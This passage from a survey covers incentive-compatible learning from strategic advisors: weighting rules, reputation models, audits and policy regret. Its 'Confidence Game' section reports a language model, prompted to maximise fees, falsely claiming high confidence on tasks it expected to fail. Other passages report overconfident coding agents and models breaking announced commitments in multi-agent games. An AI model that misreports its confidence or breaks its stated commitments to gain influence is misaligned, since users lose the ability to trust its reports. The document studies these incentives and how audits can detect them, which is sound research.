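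Exponential weighting gives these advisors a reason to lie, even if it measures loss by squared error. In an example adapted from Freeman and colleagues, a hundred forecasters start with equal weights, and the learning rate is 0.5. One forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, while the other 99 report 0%. If it rains, the others lose 39% of their weight before rescaling, so whatever weight the first forecaster keeps becomes a larger share of the total. Its accuracy therefore affects its influence more if it rains than if it stays dry, and it does best to report about 65%.

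The lie raises the forecaster's expected share by less than 1%, but moves its report by 15 percentage points. The incentive to lie shrinks with the learning rate, and at a rate of 0.02 the best report is about 50.5%. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) cites a more general 2021 result by Frongillo and colleagues. With a suitably small learning rate, the best report under exponential weighting stays within order 1/√T of the truth over T rounds, even for advisors who care about later rounds.

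Freeman and colleagues remove the temptation entirely with a rule called WSU, short for Weighted-Score Update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − λ × (own loss − average loss)),

where λ is the learning rate and the average gives each advisor's loss its current weight. The new weights add up to 1 automatically, so the learner doesn't rescale them. An advisor's new weight is now a straight-line function of its own loss. The other advisors' losses add an amount that it can't influence. To maximise its expected weight, it must minimise its expected loss, and with squared error it does this by telling the truth.

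The rule comes from betting schemes in which forecasters stake money on their accuracy. Each advisor in effect bets a fraction λ of its weight. If it bet all of its weight, one bad forecast could leave it with so little that it would take a long time to recover.

When the learner sees every advisor's forecast, it can get honest reports with little extra regret. WSU's regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for K advisors, or 429 for 100 advisors over 10,000 rounds, compared with the earlier bound of 303 for exponential weights. But WSU's bound also holds relative to what the best advisor believed, while the bound for exponential weights holds only relative to what the advisors reported.

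The loss must still be proper. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, cite a result by Roughgarden and Schrijvers for absolute error, which is not proper. With this loss, and under mild restrictions, no rule that chooses an advisor at random according to weights can guarantee that its average regret against the best advisor's beliefs shrinks to zero.

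### What honesty costs under bandit feedback

Getting advisors to report honestly seemed to hurt the learner's performance more when the learner sees only the forecast of the advisor it follows. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that pays one forecaster per event to do research, so the others never form a forecast.

The learner can again divide the observed loss by the advisor's probability of being followed. But the estimated loss of a rarely followed advisor can then be so large that the WSU formula makes its weight negative. For example, with a weight of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.02 and a loss of 1, the formula multiplies the weight by −0.98. Freeman and colleagues' bandit version, WSU-UX, prevents this by following a random advisor in a small share of rounds. Advisors can't affect who is followed in those rounds, so they still have no reason to lie. However, the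 regret bound grows as T<sup>2/3</sup> instead of √T.

In tests on forecasts of American football games, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, its exponential counterpart. These tests did not show whether WSU-UX makes people more honest, because the forecasters had made their forecasts for a different contest. Although the small difference suggested that the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound might be too pessimistic, Mortazavi and colleagues proved that for any learning rate and amount of random exploration, some sequence of losses makes WSU-UX's regret grow at least as fast as T<sup>2/3</sup>. In their construction, the learner's loss estimates for the best advisor are very noisy for much of the run.

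*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives several honest rules that do better. One slightly modifies WSU-UX, whose straight-line formula cuts an advisor's weight more than exponential weighting would when the estimated loss is large. To compensate, the modified rule multiplies each loss by 1 − λ/q before dividing it by q, the probability of following that advisor. With λ = 0.01, only 80% of the loss counts for an advisor with a probability of 0.05, compared with 98% for one with a probability of 0.5. This factor doesn't depend on the forecast, so advisors still do best by reporting honestly. Regret grows as √(KT log K), the same order as for EXP3.

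Their other rule, LB-Prod, avoids the division. After following an advisor, the learner removes a fraction of that advisor's weight equal to λ times the loss. It then divides the removed weight among all the advisors, including the one it followed, in proportion to the squares of their weights.

Suppose three advisors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and λ = 0.1. The learner follows the first advisor and has a loss of 0.8. It takes 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 from that advisor's weight and redistributes it, with 0.026 going to the first advisor, 0.009 to the second and 0.004 to the third. The new weights, rounded, are 0.486, 0.309 and 0.204.

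Returning weight in proportion to the square of each advisor's weight corrects for unequal testing. If all the advisors are equally good, one with twice the weight of another loses four times as much on average, because it is tested twice as often and has twice as much weight at stake in each test. It also gets back four times as much, so the advisors' weights stay the same on average.

With three advisors, the explicit bounds are as follows. The figures for exponential weights assume that the advisors report honestly anyway.

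| Rule | Honest report is best for a myopic advisor | Regret at most, 10,000 rounds | Regret at most, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | No | 257 | 2,567 |
| WSU-UX | Yes | 3,481 | 75,000 |
| LB-Prod | Yes | 1,518 | 18,253 |

LB-Prod's bound is still six to seven times that of exponential weights, but the ratio grows only slowly with T. Zimmert and Marinov's model also covers action recommendations, as long as the learner observes the resulting loss. An advisor that wants the milk seller to follow its advice next week does best to recommend whatever it expects to sell best this week.

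### Advisors who look further ahead

An advisor who cares about its influence over many rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting under WSU, though the gain is negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples. They proposed a lottery to prevent such misreporting but could not prove a regret bound for it. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) proves a regret bound for a related rule.

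Before each choice, the learner goes back over all past rounds, picks an advisor at random for each one, and gives that advisor a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows the advisor with the fewest points, after a small random adjustment to break ties. A forecast affects only the chance that its own advisor receives a point in that round. An honest forecast minimises that chance, so it is best whether the advisor wants to be followed in the next round, in the last round or throughout.

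With full feedback, regret is of order √(TN) log T for N advisors. With 100 advisors, √N is 4.7 times as large as the √(ln N) it replaces. Under bandit feedback, the learner sets aside separate rounds for exploration, and regret is of order T<sup>2/3</sup>N<sup>1/3</sup> log T. Komiyama and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that no exactly truthful rule can improve on T<sup>2/3</sup> here.

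The guarantee assumes that each advisor believes the rounds are independent, including the other advisors' reports, so it does not cover an advisor who expects today's forecast to influence a rival's forecast tomorrow.

### Advisors who want approval

An advisor may also have a stake in a particular decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and who asks a relative of the hall's owner for a rain forecast. The mayor can remove the incentive to lie by subtracting the forecaster's private gain from the payment whenever the forecast leads to renting the hall. To do this exactly, the mayor must know the size of that gain. If the mayor knows it only roughly, Boutilier can bound both the forecaster's incentive to lie and the harm to the mayor's decision.

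Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a learner who can decide what to approve but can't adjust the payment. In one application, an AI agent reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. A scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and a confident enough report also gets it permission to act on its own.

In the running example, the learner wants to approve agents whose true success probability is at least 0.4. An agent loses the square of any exaggeration, and approval is worth 0.09 to it on the same scale, so it will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approved. If the learner approves every report of at least 0.4, every agent with a true probability of 0.1 or more will be approved.

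The solution is to raise the threshold to 0.7. An agent at 0.4 then does equally well by reporting honestly or exaggerating, while weaker agents do better by reporting honestly.

| True success probability | Report and decision with the bar at 0.4 | Report and decision with the bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, rejected | 0.05, rejected |
| 0.2 | 0.4, approved | 0.2, rejected |
| 0.5 | 0.5, approved | 0.7, approved |
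| 0.8 | 0.8, approved | 0.8, approved |

With the higher bar, the learner approves exactly the right agents, but many of the reports are false. Every agent whose true probability of success is between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. If true probabilities are evenly spread, these agents succeed only 55% of the time on average. Their reports would mislead anyone who used them for another purpose, such as pricing insurance.

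The learner can't avoid this by making approval more gradual. If it approves a report r with probability r, every agent except those near certainty exaggerates by the same 0.045, so the learner can work out the true probabilities. But it also approves an agent whose true probability is 0.2 about a quarter of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line approval rule is best for the learner, as long as some approval threshold can deter the weaker agents. The approval probability can rise continuously, but it must do so steeply, for example from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7.

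To set the bar, the learner needs to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, but not how common good and bad agents are. If approval is really worth 0.16, agents down to 0.3 will pass a bar set at 0.7. If it is worth more than 0.36, even a bar at 1 will not deter everyone below 0.4. The learner must also commit to the bar in advance, because the bar is in the right place only if the agent knows the rule before it reports.

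### Where an AI product breaks the assumptions

These rules would be difficult to apply to an AI product that people buy for advice.

The first difficulty is payment, because a subscription costs the same whether or not the advice works, and the seller usually doesn't see the outcome. A developer can use a scoring rule in training, but customers can't set that rule or adjust it for the company's interest in keeping them. They also don't know how much the company values keeping them compared with being accurate, so they can't calculate how far to discount a confident answer.

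Users also can't make the necessary *commitment*. Few people would promise to follow, once in every ten decisions, advice they think is bad, and the seller would have no reason to believe them. One user switching to a competitor also matters little to a company with millions of customers. A business that routes many customers' requests to several AI models is in a better position because it can randomise, record outcomes and publish the rule by which models gain or lose traffic.

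The business would still have to worry about *collusion*. Two products that look like competitors may run on the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence. WSU also gives every advisor the same starting weight, so a company that enters ten copies of its model starts with ten times the influence of a company that enters one.

Even a perfect incentive only leads an advisor to report what it believes. The coding agents that gave their patches a 73% chance of success, when the true rate was 35%, may have been reporting honestly. A scoring rule can make such estimates more accurate only if the agents learn from their scores, as Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated advisors did.

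## Advisors who build trust and then exploit it

A learner who can't pay advisors by a scoring rule, or commit to a rule for weighting them, can still stop listening to them. An advisor who wants to be consulted again therefore has a reason to give good advice today. The advisor's *reputation* is the learner's current belief about its honesty or ability. Concern for its reputation restrains the advisor only as long as it values future trust more than what it could gain by deceiving the learner now.

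*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a learner who is unsure of an advisor's motives and can judge them only by what the advisor does. An advisor whose interests oppose the learner's builds credibility by giving accurate advice when little is at stake, then exploits it to mislead the learner when the stakes are high.

Suppose an advisor recommends suppliers to the milk seller in two rounds, with a stake of 1 in round 1 and 10 in round 2. The seller gains the stake if the supplier is good and loses it if the supplier is bad. The seller thinks there is a 60% chance that the advisor is loyal and always names a good supplier. Otherwise the advisor is secretly a rival, who gains whatever the seller loses and vice versa. The seller follows the advice if it is more likely to be good than bad, and drops any advisor who has named a bad supplier.

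If the rival names a bad supplier in round 1, it gains 1 and the seller never listens to it again. If it names a good one, it loses 1 but can gain 10 in the next round, for a total of 9, so it gives honest advice in round 1. A loyal advisor would have given the same advice, so the seller's belief that the advisor is loyal stays at 60%, and the seller then has a 40% chance of losing 10.

Both kinds of advisor promised 1 in round 1 and delivered 1, so both have a perfect record. A record at small stakes is evidence about advice at large stakes only if a dishonest advisor would have been tempted to cheat when the stakes were small. The virtual-currency auction gives some protection because an advisor must own enough currency to back a large promise.

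### Raising the stakes gradually

The seller could try to avoid the jump from 1 to 10. The table shows four ways to divide the same total stake of 11 between the two rounds.

| Stakes | The rival deceives in | Seller's total with a loyal advisor | Seller's total with the rival | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 10 | Round 2 | 11 | −9 | 3.0 |
| 4, then 7 | Round 1 | 11 | −4 | 5.0 |
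| 5.5, then 5.5 | Round 1 | 11 | −5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10, then 1 | Round 1 | 11 | −10 | 2.6 |

The rival deceives in round 1 if the second stake is less than double the first, because it would then lose more by advising honestly than it would gain by waiting. The seller does best with a second stake just under double the first, which exposes the rival at the lowest cost.

The same limit applies over more rounds. With stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the rival's net gain is exactly 1 whichever round it chooses to deceive in. For example, if it waits for the last round, it gains 8 but has already given up 7. If the stakes grow slightly more slowly, it does best to deceive in the first round, when the seller has only 1 to lose.

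Raising the stakes gradually works because the rival is worse off when it gives honest advice. An advisor on commission loses nothing by recommending good suppliers, so if it is patient, it will wait until the stakes are highest to give bad advice, however slowly they rise. The gradual increase then only gives it a longer record of good advice to exploit.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies rising stakes with the roles reversed. The advisor's motives are known, but the person receiving the advice may be biased and misuse it. If the possible bias is large and the recipient's initial reputation is poor, the equilibrium that is best for everyone starts with small stakes and raises them. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the initial stakes and the faster they grow.

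The schedule of rising stakes is meant to keep the biased party providing useful information, not to expose it early. It does this by making that party indifferent between behaving well and revealing its bias. Rising stakes can thus induce good behaviour for a while from someone who will eventually misbehave.

### When an error may be honest

In the example, a single bad recommendation exposes the rival because loyal advisors never make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people such as company insiders and investment gurus, whose private information is sometimes wrong. An opportunist can then mislead the market repeatedly, and investors can never be certain that the opportunist lied.

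Suppose an honest advisor's tips are right 80% of the time. An opportunist has the same information but reverses one tip in four, so its tips are right 65% of the time. An investor who starts 60% sure that the opportunist is honest will be 46% sure after one wrong tip and 65% sure after one right tip. On average, this belief takes more than 50 tips to drop to 5%. An opportunist who noticed the investor's trust falling could also stop lying until it recovered.

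Benabou and Laroque conclude that restricting trading by insiders may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. Such restrictions remove the motive for lying, so they do not depend on catching liars.

An advisor who can delete its failures is even harder to judge. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a long-lived player, either honest or opportunistic, who meets a series of short-lived players. The opportunist can erase evidence of what it did while giving up little payoff. In every equilibrium, it behaves well at least some of the time until its good record is long enough, and from then on it can earn more than it could by always behaving well. But it sacrifices a lot of payoff to build that record, and if it lives long enough, its overall payoff is close to the lowest that the others could hold it to.

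### Why an honest advisor may lie

Concern for reputation can also lead an advisor who wants only what is best for the learner to give bad advice. Morris (1997), in a working paper published in 2001 as *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist advising a policy maker. The scientist is not racist, but on one issue the best policy is one that many racists support. Recommending it would make the policy maker more likely to suspect the scientist of racism and less willing to listen later. The scientist may therefore recommend a worse policy to be able to help the policy maker later.

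A small calculation shows when this happens. A client chooses how much to invest, from nothing to a full position. Half the time the right choice is nothing, and half the time it is a full position. The client's loss is the squared distance from the right choice, multiplied by the importance of the decision. The advisor has a 60% chance of being good, meaning it shares the client's interests and is almost always right. Otherwise it is biased and always says "buy".

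Suppose buying is right, and the decision has an importance of 1. If a good advisor recommends buying, the client takes 71% of a full position, because the advice might have come from a biased advisor, and the loss is 0.08. When the investment does well, the client's trust stays at 60%, since a biased advisor would also have recommended it.

If the good advisor says "don't buy", the client loses 1. But the client now knows the advisor isn't biased and attributes the bad advice to an honest mistake. The client will therefore trust the advisor completely in the next decision, which reduces the expected loss by 0.04 times the importance of that decision. Overall, lying is better for the client if the next decision is more than 22.5 times as important as this one.

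A biased advisor who cares about the next decision can work this out too, and will also say "don't buy". In *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), when both types care much more about the second decision than the first, their first recommendations carry no information in the only equilibrium.

Small stakes make a poor test because dishonest advisors have little to gain by cheating, and honest ones have little to lose by saying whatever makes them look unbiased. Morris proves that a good advisor can tell the truth in equilibrium if the current decision is important enough, and that no advice is informative if that decision is unimportant enough.

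A good advisor's temptation to lie depends on what kind of bad advisor the client fears. If the client fears a well-informed advisor with a known bias, the temptation is always present. If the client fears an honest but poorly informed advisor, a good advisor has reason to hide only very surprising information, because poorly informed advisors are more likely to hear good things about crazy schemes. If the client fears an advisor who would disagree with them in no particular direction, concern for reputation encourages a good advisor to be honest.

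### The mechanic nobody hires

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, give a more extreme example, in which an honest mechanic's concern for his reputation drives away every customer. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repairs he made but not whether they were necessary. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good mechanic gains or loses as much from a repair as the motorist does.

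Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one −2, and staying away 0. Motorists initially think there is a 5% chance the mechanic is bad. The mechanic values each customer at 90% of the one before. The business then unravels as follows.

1. If a good mechanic is honest, he replaces half the engines he sees, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. After six in a row, the probability is 77%. Motorists stay away once it passes 67%.
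2. Suppose a good mechanic has replaced five engines in a row and the next car also needs one. Replacing it would be worth 1 to him and end his business. A tune-up would cost him 2 but prove that he isn't bad, and his later customers would be worth 9 in total. He therefore does the tune-up.
3. The motorist can predict that he will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is worth −0.5 on average, so the motorist doesn't come.
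4. The fifth replacement is now the one that would end his business, so he avoids that one instead. The same reasoning then applies to the fourth, and so on back to the first customer.

Wolitzky first assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, and shows that nobody ever hires the mechanic if he values the next customer more than 75% as much as the present one. Without that assumption, he may get some work, but its value shrinks to zero as he becomes more patient. Patience makes the good mechanic more willing to ruin a car to protect his reputation, whereas in most models of reputation it makes people behave better.

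Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) identify two conditions behind this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the advisor does that would attract them must also risk looking like the work of a bad advisor. According to Ely and Välimäki, the losses are avoidable if the customers also have long-run interests. For example, a taxi company with hundreds of cars might keep using a mechanic through a run of engine replacements to find out whether he is honest.

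Reputation worked much better in *Fool Me Once*, a laboratory experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020). Groups of one advisor and five investors played 20 rounds. The advisor received an imperfect estimate of a project's quality and told the investors whether to invest. Unless the quality was the lowest possible, the advisor earned 10 if everyone invested and 2 otherwise, even when the investors were bound to lose money.

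Advisors typically refrained from recommending investment when it was certain to hurt the investors. In another version, automated advisors always recommended investment when it benefited the advisor. They earned no more than the human advisors, and their investors earned significantly less than those advised by humans. When advisors moved to new groups, investors who knew they had given bad advice were less likely to follow their recommendations.

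These advisors had good reason to be careful. Investors learned the project's quality after every round whether or not they had invested, so an advisor couldn't hide a bad recommendation by discouraging them from investing. The payoffs also stayed the same throughout, so no round offered an unusually large reward for betraying the group.

### The Confidence Game

An AI agent can often avoid this kind of scrutiny. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a software engineer who decides whether to delegate each task to an AI coding agent. Her feedback is one-sided, since she sees the agent's result only if she delegates.

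A finished task is worth 1 to her. In the version the paper uses for its experiment, doing it herself takes effort worth 0.5 and always works, while the agent charges 0.1 and may fail. She should therefore delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent knows whether its chance is 0.85 (an easy task) or 0.15 (a hard one), and it reports one of these two numbers.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and maximises its fees. She also doesn't know whether it is able, finding 80% of tasks easy, or less able, finding only 20% easy. She updates her beliefs about both after each report and, if she delegated, after each result. Unlike the learner in a scoring scheme, she can't make the fee depend on accuracy.

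Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, because an agent could lie safely if the user believed that every report was honest. She would attribute any failure after a report of 0.85 to bad luck, since an honest report of 0.85 implies failure 15% of the time. A strategic agent could therefore report 0.85 on a hard task, collect the fee, fail, and keep its reputation.

How much a strategic agent lies depends on how easily its reputation survives. Some reputations are good enough for the user to act on a high report even if she expects every strategic agent to make one every time. The paper divides these reputations into three regions.

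| Region | After a high report, the agent keeps her trust | What a strategic agent does on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Even if it fails | Always reports 0.85 |
| Fragile | Only if it succeeds | Always reports 0.85 if it gives the present fee more than 46% of the total weight, and sometimes does so otherwise |
| Exposed | In neither case | Always reports 0.85 if it gives the present fee more than 50% of the weight, and sometimes does so otherwise |

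Suppose a user thinks an agent in the fragile region is 50% likely to be honest and 50% likely to be able. If she expects every strategic agent to report 0.85, a high report followed by a failure lowers her belief in its honesty to 13%, and she stops delegating. If the task succeeds, her belief in its ability rises to 75%, but her belief in its honesty still falls slightly, to 46%.

If she starts out 90% sure on both counts, a failure lowers her belief in the agent's honesty only to 75%, and she keeps delegating. This agent is in the robust region, so it can lie on every hard task and she will still delegate to it. She blames a failure on bad luck more readily when the agent has a better reputation.

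In equilibrium, a strategic agent may also report 0.15 on an easy task, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority. She then treats a low report as the better sign.

The theory covers only two rounds, although Arghal and colleagues argue that the second can stand for everything that comes later. It also assumes a myopic user, who never delegates in order to learn. A user with a longer relationship could compare the agent's reports with its results. An honest agent succeeds on 85% of the tasks for which it reports 0.85, while an able agent that reports 0.85 every time succeeds on 71%. Over 50 delegated tasks with that report, the honest agent would average 42.5 successes and the other agent 35.5. The honest agent would have 35 or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. A strategic agent could lie less often to avoid detection, but it would then do less harm.

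### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, in the position of the agent. They told it that it was strategic and able, that its goal was to maximise its fees, and whether the current task was easy or hard. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

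The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. Because it had been given its true chances, honest overconfidence doesn't explain the false reports. But the prompt also asked it to pursue fees and told it that a strategic agent need not report truthfully, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would lie unprompted. The rate of false reports also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

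Where theory predicted a lie on every hard task and the present fee had the most weight, the model lied on 72% of those tasks. It underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to accept a high report, its stated payoffs implied only a 68% chance that she would. It also held back from lying in the robust region, as if one failure could make her stop trusting it. A model that judged its user's trust more accurately might therefore lie more.

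In the next test, the model answered real mathematics questions without being told its chances. It answered each question twice, once when asked plainly and once as a strategic agent in the game.

| | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

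Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers, and the researchers couldn't determine why the game made them worse. The last row shows a clearer sign of trouble, which is that the model's confidence in the game was only half as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Arghal and colleagues estimated the user's loss by combining the model's reports from the first experiment with the theoretical user; no real users took part. They assumed strategic agents always report high confidence in the second round. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent.

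Lost information accounts for 71% of that loss. When the agent reports 0.85 on both easy and hard tasks, even a user who knows exactly how often it lies can't tell them apart, so she can only delegate less. She could avoid the other 29% if she knew the agent's habits and had correct beliefs about how many agents are honest and able.

A larger share of able agents reduces the loss but does not remove it. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be better off with no agent unless more than 64% of agents were able. Even if all agents were able, she would lose 36% of the potential gain.

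Repeating a game doesn't alone reliably make language models do what they said they would. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play games for ten rounds, announcing their choices before acting in each round. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 acted against all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2 acted against 90% to 100% of its announcements throughout.

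Broken announcements weren't always harmful. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. These announcements were about the models' own actions and weren't advice, but they show how much a model's honesty can vary with the situation. Across six games, the share of announcements that Claude broke ranged from 0% to 62%.

### Warnings that nobody tests

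A learner who follows advice may still not find out whether it was right. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) considers a technical advisor who warns that a project may be too difficult for the standard method. If the team uses the standard method anyway, the project fails exactly when the warning was right. If the team switches to a more expensive method that always works, nobody learns whether the switch was necessary.

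A team that trusts the advisor is more likely to pay for the expensive method, so a better reputation leads to fewer tests. The advisor doesn't know her own ability and wants others to think she is capable. Nobody in this model lies, but her concern for her reputation still affects what others learn about her.

In the paper's example, a weak advisor's warnings are right 60% of the time and a strong advisor's 75%. A finished project is worth 1. The standard method costs 0.10 and the expensive one costs 0.76. A team without practical experience of the standard method must pay another 0.01 to use it. Teams gain this experience by watching the previous team at work.

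Suppose the advisor has a 31% chance of being strong. An experienced team uses the standard method and the project fails, which confirms her warning and raises her reputation to 36%. The next team would still choose the standard method, but by a margin of less than 0.01, so the advisor holds back the next project. The following team then has no work to watch and misses its chance to learn, which adds the 0.01 needed to make it choose the expensive method. The advisor then resumes her recommendations and faces few tests.

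Lashkery and Lukyanov show that she holds back the project because doing so changes what the next team will do. If the team kept its experience during the pause, she would rather let the project go ahead.

The only remaining check on her is an outside review, which has a 1% chance of happening after each project. A review is favourable 40% of the time for a weak advisor and 60% of the time for a strong one. The teams go back to the standard method once a weak advisor has had one more unfavourable review than favourable ones, which takes an average of five reviews, or 500 projects. The figure is specific to this example, but the delay is long because reviews are rare and unreliable.

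### Audits and outside checks

More frequent reviews would shorten the wait. If nobody changed their behaviour, a 10% chance of review would cut it from 500 projects to 50. The firm could also ask a few randomly chosen teams to use the standard method despite the warning. At a reputation of 36%, an inexperienced team that did so would lose only about 0.004 in expected value. One wrong warning would then be enough for later teams to return to the standard method.

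The firm would have to pay for an audit because only later teams would benefit. The advisor might also respond by holding back more projects, so an audit works best when the advisor can't choose which cases go ahead.

Audits can deter deliberate deception as well as measure ability. Suppose an audit catches a lie with probability a before the learner acts on it. A successful lie gains the advisor G, and getting caught loses it future business worth V. The advisor expects to lose by lying if a is greater than G/(G + V). If V is 40, deterring a lie worth 10 takes just over a 20% chance of catching it, but deterring a lie worth 1,000 takes just over 96%. The learner can check routine advice at random but needs to check nearly every decision that is worth far more to the advisor than the whole relationship.

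The check must also reveal a lie when there is one. A failed task in the Confidence Game doesn't reveal a lie, because honest agents fail too. The user could learn more by giving the agent tasks she has already solved, mixed in with the rest so that it can't recognise them. She would then also see its results on tasks where it reported low confidence.

Outside checks can protect honest advisors too. If an independent inspector confirmed that each engine had needed replacing, the good mechanic could replace six in a row without losing his customers. Checking the outcome would do less for the honest investment advisor in the earlier example. The client can see afterwards that buying was right but still suspects bias, because a biased advisor would also have said to buy. Barring advisors from trading in what they recommend would help more, since it removes the reason for the suspicion.

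## Advice whose effects last or cannot be undone

An airline that cuts its fares on an advisor's recommendation sees this week's bookings at once, but its competitors may take months to respond. A driver who tries a new route to work doesn't have this problem, because one car hardly affects the traffic. De Farias and Megiddo, in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, use this contrast to introduce *reactive environments*, which respond to what the learner does. The reward in one round then depends partly on whose advice the learner followed earlier, so the learner can misjudge an advisor by testing it for only one round.

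### Following one advisor for a stretch

Suppose the learner plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The opponent plays *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. One advisor always recommends cooperating and the other always recommends defecting. The learner would earn 3 per round by always following the first advisor and about 1 by always following the second.

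A learner who alternates between the two advisors every round reaches the opposite conclusion. It earns 5 whenever it defects, because the opponent is copying its earlier cooperation, and 0 whenever it cooperates, because the opponent is copying its earlier defection. If the learner instead follows each advisor for n rounds before switching, cooperation averages 3 − 3/n per round and defection averages 1 + 4/n, so cooperation looks better only if n is at least 4.

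The learner usually doesn't know how long the environment takes to respond. The rule in de Farias and Megiddo's earlier paper, *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, therefore makes the tests longer and longer. It divides time into phases:

1. In phase i, the learner picks an advisor at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise it picks the advisor with the highest average reward so far.
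2. It follows that advisor for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, three the third time, and so on.
3. It updates the advisor's average, counting only rewards it received while following that advisor.

In the long run, the learner earns at least as much per round as any advisor earned during the phases when the learner followed it. For the learner to match what the best advisor would have earned if followed from the start, the environment must also be *flexible*, meaning that an advisor's average reward settles at the same value whatever happened before the learner began following it. A tit-for-tat opponent meets this condition, but an opponent who never forgives a defection does not, because a single test of the advisor who recommends defecting would permanently cut the value of cooperating from 3 to 0.

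The rule is also slow because, with an exploration probability of 1/i, the learner picks an advisor at random only about 14 times in the first million phases. In their second paper, de Farias and Megiddo find that the number of phases needed to guarantee a good result can grow exponentially with the number of advisors. A probability that falls more slowly, such as 1/√i, gives about 2,000 random picks in a million phases and makes the growth polynomial. Doing all the testing first is also quick, but the learner then can't notice later changes in the environment.

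### Policy regret

Ordinary regret bounds, such as the one for Exp4, don't capture these effects. Let x<sub>t</sub> be the learner's action in round t and f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) its loss, which may depend on all its actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner with someone who took another action y in every round:

Σ f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) − Σ f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>, y).

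In the second sum, the environment still reacts to the learner's original actions, as if the learner had secretly played y. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this situation could never occur. Their alternative, *policy regret*, lets the environment react to y as well:

Σ f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) − Σ f<sub>t</sub>(y, …, y).

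Against tit for tat, a learner who always defects has no ordinary regret, because defecting is the better reply to either move the opponent makes. Its policy regret is about 2 per round, since steady cooperation would have earned 3 instead of 1. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. Against tit for tat it does not, because a learner who always cooperates has no policy regret compared with always cooperating or always defecting, but has an ordinary regret of 2 per round.

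Arora, Dekel and Tewari also show how to adapt an ordinary learning rule when each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds, then gives the rule the average loss as if the batch were one round. Only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect actions from earlier batches, so the average over a long batch mostly reflects the repeated action. For a fixed set of actions, this gives policy regret of order T<sup>2/3</sup> instead of the usual √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

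Accurate advice about how the environment reacts can shorten these trials. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a player whose opponent is also learning. Without advice, the player would need exponentially many rounds against some opponents to find a nearly optimal strategy to commit to. With a good enough simulator of the opponent, a polynomial number is enough in many games. But in general, no rule guarantees both nearly optimal results when predictions of the opponent's payoffs are accurate and low ordinary regret when they are wrong.

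If an action's effects can last forever, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose a learner has probability p of starting with an action that causes a loss of 1 in every later round, while any other first action causes no loss. Over T rounds, the learner's policy regret is about pT. Its ordinary regret is zero, for the same reason that the bankrupt milk seller's was almost zero.

### A test that can end all reward

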